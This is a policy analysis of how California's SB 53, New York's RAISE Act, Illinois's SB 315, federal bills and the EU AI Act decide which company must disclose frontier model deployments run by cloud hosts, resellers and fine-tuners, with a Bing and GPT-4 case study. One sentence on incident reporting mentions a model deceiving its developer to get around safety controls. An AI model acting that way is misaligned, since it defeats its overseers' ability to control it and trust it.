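# Which model deployments a frontier AI developer must disclose when partners operate its systems

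## How frontier models reach users, and what has to be disclosed

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at the leading edge of what the technology can do. Because the term is imprecise in ordinary use, lawmakers define it by the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The developer of such a model is the company that trained it or had it trained. Many people never deal with the developer and instead use the model through a partner, a company that hosts, resells, integrates or modifies the model under an agreement with the developer. A partner may be a cloud provider that runs a copy of the model, a software firm that has built it into its own product, or a business that has retrained it for a narrower job.

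Disclosure laws for these models are recent. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws that also cover transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU AI Act puts duties on whoever places a general-purpose model on the European market. Laws like these require a company to report on the models it deploys, so someone has to decide which deployments belong to which company. A deployment is a particular operator's use of a model in a particular setting. A boundary rule assigns each deployment to the developer, to a partner or to both.

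A lot of activity falls on the disputed side of that line. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received 48% of its revenue through Google, Amazon and Microsoft in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report republished by the research organisation GovAI, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that California wants disclosure to provide evidence about the risks of frontier AI to base later policy on, and company claims that public bodies can verify. If nobody reports on a large share of a model's use, the evidence will leave out about that share.

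### From trained model to service

A trained language model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Apple's AFM 3 Core, a model small enough to fit on a phone, has about 3 billion. During training, the developer's software hides words in a huge body of text, has the model predict them, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) trace the model's range of abilities to this stage, because a model that can fill in blanks in arbitrary text develops an internal representation it can use for tasks it wasn't trained on. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

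Inference is running the model on a request. The model takes in text as tokens, which are small chunks of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Large models need racks of specialised chips for this, which developers commonly rent. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. The inference stack is the servers and software that keep the model running.

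Customers usually reach the stack through an application programming interface (API), an address where a customer's program sends requests and gets answers back. Customers pay for output and have no access to the weights. The API's operator can count requests, limit them and cut a customer off.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's discharge letters. It changes the model's weights or adds new ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was built, and that the original developer may not know that anyone has done so, or why. The developer's lack of knowledge causes much of the trouble with disclosure.

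Users interact with more than a model. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that official definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" are often vague and inconsistent, especially about where the model ends and the system begins. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of the trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. They illustrate the distinction with AlienChat, a Chinese app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held the app's developers responsible, and did not blame the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the obscene output. The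 criminal verdict does not settle who should file a report, but it shows that the company that trained a model may not be the one that shaped what users saw, and that the second company may hold the facts that matter.

### Six arrangements

Deployments differ in who runs the model, who holds the weights, who has altered them, and whose name the user sees. The six combinations below cover most of the market.

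| Arrangement | Runs the model | Holds the weights | Has altered the model | Name the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct service | Developer, on rented servers | Developer | No one else | Developer's |
| 2. Cloud copy | Cloud provider | Developer and cloud provider | No one else | Developer's |
| 3. API resale | Developer | Developer | No one else | Reseller's |
| 4. Hosted fine-tune | Developer | Developer | Customer, through the API | Customer's choice |
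| 5. Weight transfer | Partner | Developer and partner | Partner | Partner's |
| 6. Open download | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone's choice |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude in both of the first two ways. In the direct service, described in Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the models and AWS supplies sign-in and billing. In the cloud copy, sold through Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the stack. AWS's *Data protection* describes how AWS makes a "deep copy" of the provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter. Customers pay Amazon for a model called Claude in both cases, so they can't tell from the invoice or the name which arrangement they are using. AWS's guide for start-ups, *Build AI agents that scale*, nevertheless treats the question of who operates the stack as the most basic distinction between the options.

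The news site Parameter reports that Salesforce has embedded Claude in Agentforce 360, which it sells to businesses under its own brand. Parameter does not specify how Salesforce accesses Claude. If Salesforce calls Anthropic's API, this is a straightforward case of API resale. If it uses a copy hosted by a cloud provider, three companies are involved, with Anthropic training the model, the cloud provider running it and Salesforce selling it. Such chains are common. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note that several intermediaries may adapt a model in sequence or in parallel, much as car parts pass through several manufacturers.

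In a hosted fine-tune, the altered weights stay on the host's systems. According to AWS's *Security, privacy, and responsible AI*, when a customer tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS makes a private copy for that customer alone. This fits the fourth arrangement exactly only when the model is Amazon's own, because Amazon is then both developer and host. When the model is another company's, the cloud provider holds the tuned copy, so the case has features of both a hosted fine-tune and a cloud copy.

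The nearest public case of a weight transfer is Apple's deal with Google, though it may not involve one. Google (2026) announced jointly with Apple in January that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June, Apple's executives said that Apple had trained four of its five models on proprietary data and refined them with Gemini's outputs, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). This technique is called distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. The fifth model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. If Apple used Gemini only for distillation, Gemini's weights never left Google and Apple has trained models of its own. Earlier press reports, collected in *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, suggested an arrangement closer to a weight transfer,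 in which Apple would have access to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters under a cloud-computing contract and not a licence. The two companies disclosed neither financial nor technical details when they announced the deal, so outsiders can only guess how to classify it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights for open download, anyone can alter them and run the result anywhere without a negotiated agreement. These users are therefore not partners, and the developer may never learn that their deployments exist. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who independently fine-tunes an existing model for a local purpose in the EU, although the model's original training may have broken European data protection law.

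### What there is to disclose

"Disclosure" covers several documents that have little in common apart from the name, and a boundary that suits one can be wrong for another.

The best-known disclosure is the transparency report, which SB 53 requires a developer to publish before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must add more about risk. Nearly all of this information comes from training and testing, so the developer has it no matter who runs the model. The partner's role can matter in deciding whether a release made only through a partner triggers the duty to publish,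 and whether a partner's changes have produced a model that needs its own report. The release date can also differ by platform. New Claude models typically arrive on Anthropic's own platform on AWS the same day as on its main API, while Bedrock follows Amazon's schedule.

A proposed deployment inventory would list the channels, operators and versions through which a model is in use. SB 53 does not require one. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations under the act, and an inventory is not among them. Companies may need one anyway, because the Mondaq guide tells lawyers to identify all uses that may constitute "deployment", which is hard to do without a list. The list would be long, since Anthropic's platform on AWS alone offers fifteen Claude models. A single product can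 also need several entries, some with different operators. Apple's assistant, for example, uses software that sends each query to one of several models, on the phone or in the cloud, depending on how hard the query is. An inventory also needs a broader scope than any of the other disclosures, because it is meant to show deployments beyond the developer's own servers.

Usage figures, which are not among the act's six main obligations either, would record how much a model is used, in tokens processed, customers served and perhaps countries reached. The operator measures this usage, and for a cloud copy the operator is the cloud provider, which also sets the limits and bills customers. Revenue is a poor substitute for usage figures. Anthropic's 48% counts what customers buy through their cloud accounts, and since AWS also bills for the platform that Anthropic operates itself, the figure probably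 mixes direct service with cloud copies. It therefore cannot be used to work out how much of Claude's usage takes place on servers that Anthropic does not run.

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 sales through the cloud marketplaces at about $2.16 billion, of which the cloud companies kept roughly 16%. The journalist 龙 describes a dispute over how to account for these sales in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Anthropic books the full amount as revenue because it considers itself the "principal" in the sale, responsible for the price and for delivering the service. OpenAI reportedly told investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it follows accounting standards. Whichever company is right, a sale can count as Anthropic's revenue even when AWS runs the model.

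A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include unauthorised access to weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A partner may learn of an incident before the developer does, for example if weights are stolen from a cloud provider or an injury is reported to a reseller's help desk. The Mondaq guide warns that the act does not define "discover". It is therefore unclear whether the reporting period has begun if a partner knows of an incident and the developer does not.

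Large developers must also send the same office a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This covers use within the developer's own organisation, not use by customers. Use by subsidiaries, contractors and partners who try a model before release is harder to classify.

AB 2013, another California law that took effect on the same day as SB 53, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. According to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*, "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, and fine-tuning can count. Systems available only within a corporate family are exempt. A small company that fine-tunes a frontier model and offers it to the public may therefore have to publish this summary under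 AB 2013, while SB 53 applies to the company that trained the original model.

### Two kinds of error

If a boundary rule is too narrow, a deployment may go unreported. If it is too broad, two companies may report the same deployment, and if it puts the duty in the wrong place, the company that has to report may be unable to know the facts. Wang and colleagues call rules with similar faults under-inclusive or over-inclusive. Their example is the compute threshold, which can miss a misinformation bot that took little computing power and cover a climate model that took a great deal.

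A disclosure rule could fail in two ways for Claude on Bedrock. If the rule made AWS alone responsible because AWS runs the deployment, the duty might fall on no one, since SB 53 binds companies that have trained a frontier model and AWS did not train Claude. If the rule made Anthropic responsible for everything, Anthropic would have to report on events whose logs are in accounts it cannot access.

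How much harm an error does depends on the document. For incidents, a missing report is worse than a duplicate, which means an extra phone call for the state office and may contain something the first report left out. But counting the same billion tokens twice produces a false total, and nobody reading that total can tell it's wrong.

Product liability deals with long supply chains by holding everyone in the chain liable to the injured person and letting them settle afterwards who pays. Wang and colleagues see no difficulty in principle with many roles, provided someone is liable in the end. That works for compensation because the companies can move money between them later. It works less well for disclosure, since a regulator needs the facts at a certain time from someone who has them, and dividing the costs later doesn't recover a missing log. Their more specific worry does apply to disclosure,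 though. Fine-tuning changes the product itself, so nobody can cleanly separate which company is behind which behaviour.

### Standards for judging a rule

Five standards help in comparing boundary rules: completeness, the reporter's access to the facts, resistance to evasion, ease of checking from outside, and cost.

Disclosure is complete when every deployment has a reporter. Incidents need at least one reporter, and a second does no harm. Usage figures need exactly one, or else a way to subtract the overlap. This is complicated by customers who can run the same work on Anthropic's platform and on Bedrock and switch between them when one fails, so a single application may change operators within a day.

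Reed and colleagues make the case for considering who has access to the facts. Developers know the limits and known failures of their models but not how others will use them. The companies that adapt a model know the context in which it will be used, but they are often smaller and less technically able. Users understand their own use best but may not know about faults further up the supply chain. Because no party has all this information, Reed and colleagues conclude that a rule placing all responsibility on one party makes it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. Contracts can require companies to share some of what they know. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting, compulsory for certain models, that allows AWS to share customers' data with the model's provider, though AWS's European documentation calls it a legacy setting. Access therefore depends partly on what the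 companies have agreed, and a law could push them to agree to share more.

Companies may evade a rule that depends on a feature they can easily change. Wang and colleagues give the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and the resulting crops fell outside the rules but may be no safer. Similarly, a boundary rule based only on brand would give developers a reason to change the label, and one based only on who runs the servers would give them a reason to let a cloud company do so, even though nothing would change for the user.

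Features that make a rule hard to evade also tend to be hard to see. Anyone can read the name on a product, but few people outside the companies know where the weights are or who can change them, as the Apple case shows. This matters a lot for SB 53 if Ziosi and colleagues are right that it is designed to trust and then verify, because the state would need information it can check. A published contract term or a register of operators would help with that in a way that a private understanding between two companies would not.

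Disclosure creates work for the companies that report and the officials who read the reports. Parameter reports that more than 100,000 enterprise clients run Claude through AWS. Listing every client would require a database that somebody has to keep up to date, while a list of cloud providers would fit on a page. Wang and colleagues add that blurred roles make oversight more expensive, since a court or regulator has to work out who changed what. They also give the best practical argument for starting with developers, which is that developers are few, hold the core components and keep some power over what they release. Questioning a handful of developers takes less work than questioning a hundred thousand customers, but a developer may not have the answer when the question concerns a copy of its model on a cloud provider's systems.

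## Making a model available to a third party: the definition in US state laws

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must provide a transparency report when it deploys a model. The act defines "deploy" more narrowly than engineers do, who use the word for putting software into operation for any users. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy of the text, defines it as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" so that the third party can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. A developer has not deployed a model if it runs the model only for its own staff, or if it gives outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it.

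Any one of the four purposes is enough, and together they cover all six arrangements. Someone typing into the developer's own app is using the model, and so is a reseller that sends requests through the API. A customer who fine-tunes the model on the developer's servers is modifying it. A cloud provider that loads the weights onto its own machines is copying it, and a software firm that builds it into an office product is combining it with other software. Anyone who downloads published weights can do all four. The act sets no minimum number of users and does not require a public launch, so an exclusive deal with a single partner counts as a deployment.

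The duty falls on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model or initiated the training of one. Hosting or selling a model does not make a company a frontier developer. The word "initiated" seems to cover a company that orders a model and has someone else train it. If Apple had commissioned Google to train a new model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, both might be frontier developers. Few companies qualify so far. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a handful of models exceed that threshold, with about 30 projected by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

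The report can be short. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions that apply generally. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its published safety framework. The developer must publish all this on its own website before or at the time of deployment. It may do so in a system card, the technical document that AI companies were already issuing with new models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice, and the system-card rule fits that description.

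Nothing on the list concerns distribution, so the developer does not have to name its partners, say how many it has, or state which of them hold the weights. Because the report covers only restrictions that apply generally, the developer can also leave out a condition that applies to only one partner.

### One report for each model

The duty to publish a report applies only to a new or substantially modified model. If Anthropic trains a Claude model above the threshold and offers it through its own API on Monday, through Bedrock on Wednesday and through Google's cloud a month later, it must publish a report by Monday. The two later releases make the model available to other third parties, so they are also deployments under the act, but they don't require another report because the model is no longer new.

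The act doesn't say when a model stops being new, so on a strict reading a model might still be new after two days. This would make little practical difference, because the report already on Anthropic's website would contain everything required in a second report, and the act requires only one release date per model, not one per platform. The same applies to the tenth partner, and probably to a model that was already on the market when SB 53 took effect and that a new partner adopts in 2026.

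Licensing a model to a new partner can still make its transparency report out of date. For example, a developer might list coding and office work as intended uses, then license the model to a company that automates biology laboratories. SB 53 does not require the developer to revise the report for that reason. Large developers must review their safety frameworks every year. The law also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an outdated list of intended uses will seldom count as one.

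There is a good case for attaching the duty to the model. Most of the report would be identical for every partner, so repeating it would add work and little information. Developers also can't easily evade the rule by changing the sales channel, because a developer that launches only through a partner has still made the model available to a third party. The drawback is that the reports can't show where models are in use. A model with one corporate customer can have the same report as a model used in a thousand products, so anyone who wanted an inventory of deployments would have to build it from other sources.

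### Partners that have trained models of their own

A partner that has never trained a frontier model, or had one trained, does not have to publish a transparency report under SB 53, however many people it serves. If a reseller offered a frontier model under its own brand, the only report would be the one on the original developer's website.

Google's position is less clear, because it sells access to Claude and also develops Gemini. If any Gemini model has passed the threshold, Google is a frontier developer. SB 53 requires "a frontier developer" to publish a report before deploying "a new frontier model", and the sentence does not limit this duty to models the developer trained. Taken literally, it would require Google to publish its own report on a new Claude model above the threshold before offering it to cloud customers, while a host that had trained no models would be exempt.

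The literal reading is probably wrong, because the extra summaries for large developers concern assessments under the company's own framework, which covers its own models. Google could hardly summarise tests that Anthropic ran under Anthropic's framework. But California's text still leaves room to argue for the literal reading. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill discussed below, rules it out by placing the duty on "the frontier developer of such model", and New York's first version of its law had a similar phrase.

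### Third parties and affiliates

SB 53 does not define "third party", according to the codified definitions reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack. It does define "affiliate", as a person that, directly or through intermediaries, controls another person, is controlled by them, or shares a controller with them. The act's $500 million revenue test combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation counts as a large frontier developer.

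It is unclear whether an affiliate can be a third party. In everyday business language, a third party is someone outside the group, and most people would call a parent company's use of its subsidiary's model internal. But the legislature expressly treated a company and its affiliates as a unit in the revenue test and did not mention affiliates in the definition of "deploy", which suggests that an affiliate could count as a third party.

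Whether affiliates count as third parties affects how easily a company could avoid the rule. Suppose a developer hands a model to a sales subsidiary, which offers it to the public. If the subsidiary is not a third party, the handover is not a deployment. The subsidiary is not a frontier developer either, because it has trained nothing, so on that reading nobody has to report. A court could avoid this result by treating affiliates as third parties, but much use inside corporate groups would then count as deployment. It would be less disruptive to hold that the developer makes the model available to the public through its subsidiary, since the definition does not require the developer to deal with customers directly.

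Most partners are not affiliates, so this problem doesn't affect them. An investor or major customer becomes an affiliate only if it has control, a term SB 53 also doesn't define. If a shareholder lacks control, the two companies are still third parties to each other. The Illinois statute gives some support to this reading. It requires large developers to hire a "third party" as auditor and separately forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other. The ban would be unnecessary if companies with financial ties could never be third parties.

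### Whether a host counts

Developers rent much of their computing power, so a model's weights may be stored on another company's machines long before anyone buys access. If storing the weights there is enough to make the model available to a third party, the developer's report is due earlier than most people would expect.

The wording gives this view some support, because a host is a separate company that receives the weights, and copying is one of the four purposes. The legislature wrote an exception for development and evaluation and could have written another for hosting. The act also addresses stolen weights, which favours a broad reading because each additional holder is another place someone could steal them from.

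But a host that only stores a model holds it on the developer's behalf and has no permission to use it for its own purposes. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities, which suggests that storing a model is different from deploying it. The act also requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", so lawmakers evidently expected weights to exist for a time before release. If storing a model on rented servers counted as making it available to a third party, a developer that kept a finished model for its own researchers would have to publish a release date even though it had not released the model.

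The warehouse argument is persuasive for a host that acts only on the developer's instructions. It is much weaker for Bedrock, where AWS keeps its copy of the model in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter and sells access to its own customers. A sensible test would be whether the host may do anything with the model on its own behalf. That would exclude the servers behind a developer's direct service and include most cloud copies.

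For a cloud copy, the dispute affects only when the developer must publish. Bedrock's customers are third parties under any reading, so the developer must publish by the time the first of them gets access. Under the broad reading, it must publish before it hands over the weights, which could be days or weeks earlier. The difference disappears if the developer has already launched the model on its own service, so the dispute matters most when a cloud provider gets a model first or exclusively.

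California has no scheduled process for settling these points. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. This review does not have to cover "deploy" or "third party". Ziosi and colleagues count which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The definition of deployment deserves the same attention because it determines when a covered company has to publish anything.

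### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "deploy" differently, as using a frontier model or making it "foreseeably available" to third parties. A developer's own use therefore counted, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The word "foreseeably" also made it easier to hold a developer responsible for what its partners did next, because a developer that supplied a reseller could foresee that the reseller's customers would get the model. Illinois lawmakers considered a bill with similar wording, according to Illinois General Assembly records.

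That first version also provided that if a company transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient became the "large developer" and took over the duties. Partners in the six arrangements normally receive a licence or a service while the original developer keeps its rights, so the clause would not usually have applied to them. It was suited to an outright sale, for instance by a laboratory that was closing down.

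Under the first version, a partner might also have become a large developer by training its own models on a developer's outputs (distillation), even if it never held the original weights. A model distilled from a larger frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the computing cost of distilling it was above $5 million. Its maker was a large developer only if it had also spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

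New York has since replaced these provisions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the earlier article. It uses California's definition of "deploy" word for word and omits the transfer clause and the distillation rule. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

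The deletion changed which company has the duties when a model is sold outright. Suppose a company trains a frontier model and sells it to another company that has never trained one. Under the final text, the sale makes the model available to a third party, so the seller must publish a transparency report by the date of the sale if it has not already. The buyer is not a frontier developer, so it can then offer the model to the public without publishing anything. Under the first version, the duties would have passed to the buyer, which would control the model and know how people were using it.

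New York also requires a separate filing. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years, when its details materially change, or when "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not its models, partners or channels. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), a copy of the codified provision, shows that the state must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The public will therefore have a register of large developers, but not of their deployments.

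The penalty provision for this filing does not make clear whether partners can be fined. The duty to file falls on large frontier developers, but the state may fine "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without the required disclosure. A cloud provider running someone else's model operates it. The better reading is that the fine does not apply to a partner with no duty to file. But the final text does not define "operate" or "large frontier model", so a cautious host might ask the developer for proof of filing.

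Illinois joined California and New York on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of "deploy" but adds research to the exception for development and evaluation. It has no clause that moves developer status to a buyer. Like New York, Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it when a model changes owners, though Illinois's ordinary renewal is annual. Large developers must also put their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

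SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it applies to the same class of developers as the New York and California laws. The law's more important addition begins in 2028, when large frontier developers must start hiring an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the section that contains the transparency report. To do that properly, the auditor must find out when the developer first made each model available to a third party, and may need to see partner contracts. In California, an outsider who suspects that a company secretly supplied a model to a partner has no comparable way to check.

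New York and Illinois also define "person", a term missing from SB 53's list of definitions, to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". A developer and partner that train a model together could therefore be a single frontier developer. A company might also argue that its closest partner is not a third party because the two act in concert. That argument would be weak for an ordinary hosting or resale contract, in which each company sells something to the other.

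Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, but New York's civil penalty for failing to publish applies only to large frontier developers. The Illinois Senate's version of SB 315 has the same limit. A small frontier developer that licenses its only model to one big partner must therefore publish a report, but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

### Federal proposals

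No federal bill discussed here is law, but two show other ways to define deployment. The first is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Its text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026) follows California's definition of "deploy" and adds a reference to interstate or foreign commerce.

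Unlike California's law, the bill would require a second report when a developer significantly changes how it deploys a model, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill counts such a change as a substantial modification, and its examples are releasing weights, enabling a new way to fine-tune the model, and adding a feature. A developer that had offered a model only through its API might therefore need to produce a new report when it first gave a partner the weights, even though the weights had not changed. Adding a tenth reseller on the same API would still not require one. This seems a sensible compromise, because it covers only the changes in distribution that alter the risk. The details would depend on criteria that a Commerce Department official would have to issue within 180 days.

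The bill would also let a developer postpone publication when confidentiality obligations cover a deployment for security or national security reasons, provided that the developer sent the report to the government first. SB 53 has no such provision. It allows developers to redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must still publish the redacted version on time.

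The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would have left in place laws on distribution, offering and use after deployment. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum expects the effect to be greatest for laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and warns that the line between development and deployment is hard to draw. For example, making a model available triggers the duty to produce a transparency report, but the report mostly covers how the developer built and tested the model.

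Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the second bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025). Under the bill, a developer deploys an advanced AI system when it releases, sells or otherwise provides access to the system "outside the custody of the developer". The definition expressly includes publishing an open-source system.

The phrase has two possible meanings. It could mean that the *system* has to leave the developer's custody. Cloud copies, weight transfers and open downloads would then be deployments, but direct service, API resale and hosted fine-tunes might not be, because the developer keeps the weights. It could instead mean only that *people* outside the company get access, in which case all six arrangements count and the test comes close to California's. The second meaning fits the words "sell" and "otherwise provide access" better,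 and the first would leave out the most common way of selling frontier models, which is to run them on the developer's own servers. Custody is still useful for a narrower purpose, because a developer that gives it up may lose the ability to monitor or withdraw the model.

This bill also has the broadest definition of a developer, covering anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in commerce. A company that bought a model outright would become a developer by owning it, which achieves much of what New York's deleted clause was meant to do. A partner that substantially modified the weights would also become a developer, and the company that built the original model would remain one.

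| Text | Status in December 2026 | What counts as deploying | Who can be the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Making the model available to a third party | Whoever trained it or initiated its training |
| RAISE Act, first version (New York) | Repealed | Own use, or making it foreseeably available to third parties | A company with large training costs, or the buyer of all its rights |
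| RAISE Act, final version (New York) | In force from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill | As in SB 53, in interstate or foreign commerce | As in SB 53 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal) | Bill | Providing access outside the developer's custody | Whoever designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system |

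### Bing and GPT-4

Microsoft's use of GPT-4 shows how the California definition would work when a partner launches a model before its developer announces it. Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chat service on February 7, 2023, without naming the OpenAI model behind it. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, and Microsoft confirmed that day that Bing had been running on it, which meant members of the public had been using the model for five weeks before the announcement. According to later press reports, Microsoft had also tested an early version with Bing users in India without first getting approval from the two companies' joint safety board.

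SB 53 did not exist at the time, and GPT-4 would probably have been too small for the law to cover. OpenAI never disclosed how much computation it used, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. A more useful case to consider is a developer releasing a larger model in the same way today.

The report would have been due by February 7, the day of the Bing preview, because OpenAI had by then made the model available to Microsoft for use in a commercial product. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, but it was not an affiliate unless its stake gave it control, and even an affiliate might count as a third party. Waiting until OpenAI's own announcement in March would have made the report five weeks late.

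The report might have been due much earlier, because Microsoft had to receive the model before it could build Bing around it. The act exempts access that is primarily for developing or evaluating *the frontier model*, which arguably doesn't cover building a search product that combines the model with other software. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to publish before Microsoft's engineers started work. If their work counted mainly as evaluation, the report would have been due closer to the public preview.

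The Indian test is harder to classify. A company that tries a model on a small share of users to see how it behaves can plausibly call that evaluation, even though the users think they are using an ordinary search engine. Location might also matter, because California's definition of "deploy" has no territorial limit, while New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A test run only in India, on a model built in California, could fall outside New York's law.

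SB 53 does not require a joint board, so the missing approval alone would not have breached it. But a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it reviews risk assessments before deciding to deploy. If OpenAI's framework had included the board's approval, OpenAI could have breached the law by supplying the model for a test the board had not approved, even though Microsoft ran the test. Microsoft would have had the same duty only under its own framework.

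With a timely report, the public would have learned in early February that OpenAI had released a new frontier model and what it was for. If OpenAI had qualified as a large developer, the report would also have included what its risk assessments had found. The report would not have had to mention Microsoft, so people chatting with Bing could have read all of it without learning that it described the model they were using.

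## Placing a model on the market under one's own name: the EU rule

The EU AI Act takes its rule for deciding which company is responsible from European product law, under which a manufacturer answers for its product no matter how many shops sell it. Similarly, the Act's disclosure duties for a general-purpose AI model fall on the model's provider. To apply the Act to a launch like the Bing preview, a regulator would have to find out which company placed GPT-4 on the European market, which may not be the company whose product people were using.

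The rule uses three definitions from the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of that article of the Act. A provider develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means "the first making available" of it on the Union market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

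A company is a provider only if it developed the model or had it developed, and also placed it on the EU market. Putting its own name on another company's model doesn't by itself make a reseller the provider, because the reseller neither developed the model nor had it developed. A laboratory that trains a model only for research and never supplies it to anyone has not placed it on the market.

The Act covers much smaller models than SB 53. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes the model poses systemic risk and adds further duties. Based on outside estimates of its training compute, GPT-4 would fall under those stricter duties,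 although it is probably too small for SB 53.

The Commission published the guidelines in July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), that text was a draft awaiting translation, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) dates the formal enactment to November. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for models and bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so companies have good reason to follow them.

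### Why only the first supply counts

Suppose a developer opens its API to American customers in March and to European customers in April, and Amazon adds the model to its European data centres in May. The developer places the model on the Union market in April. The American launch doesn't count because it happened outside the Union, and Amazon's launch only further supplies a model already on the Union market. As in California, the developer doesn't have to repeat the process for each new channel, and the rule produces no record of later channels.

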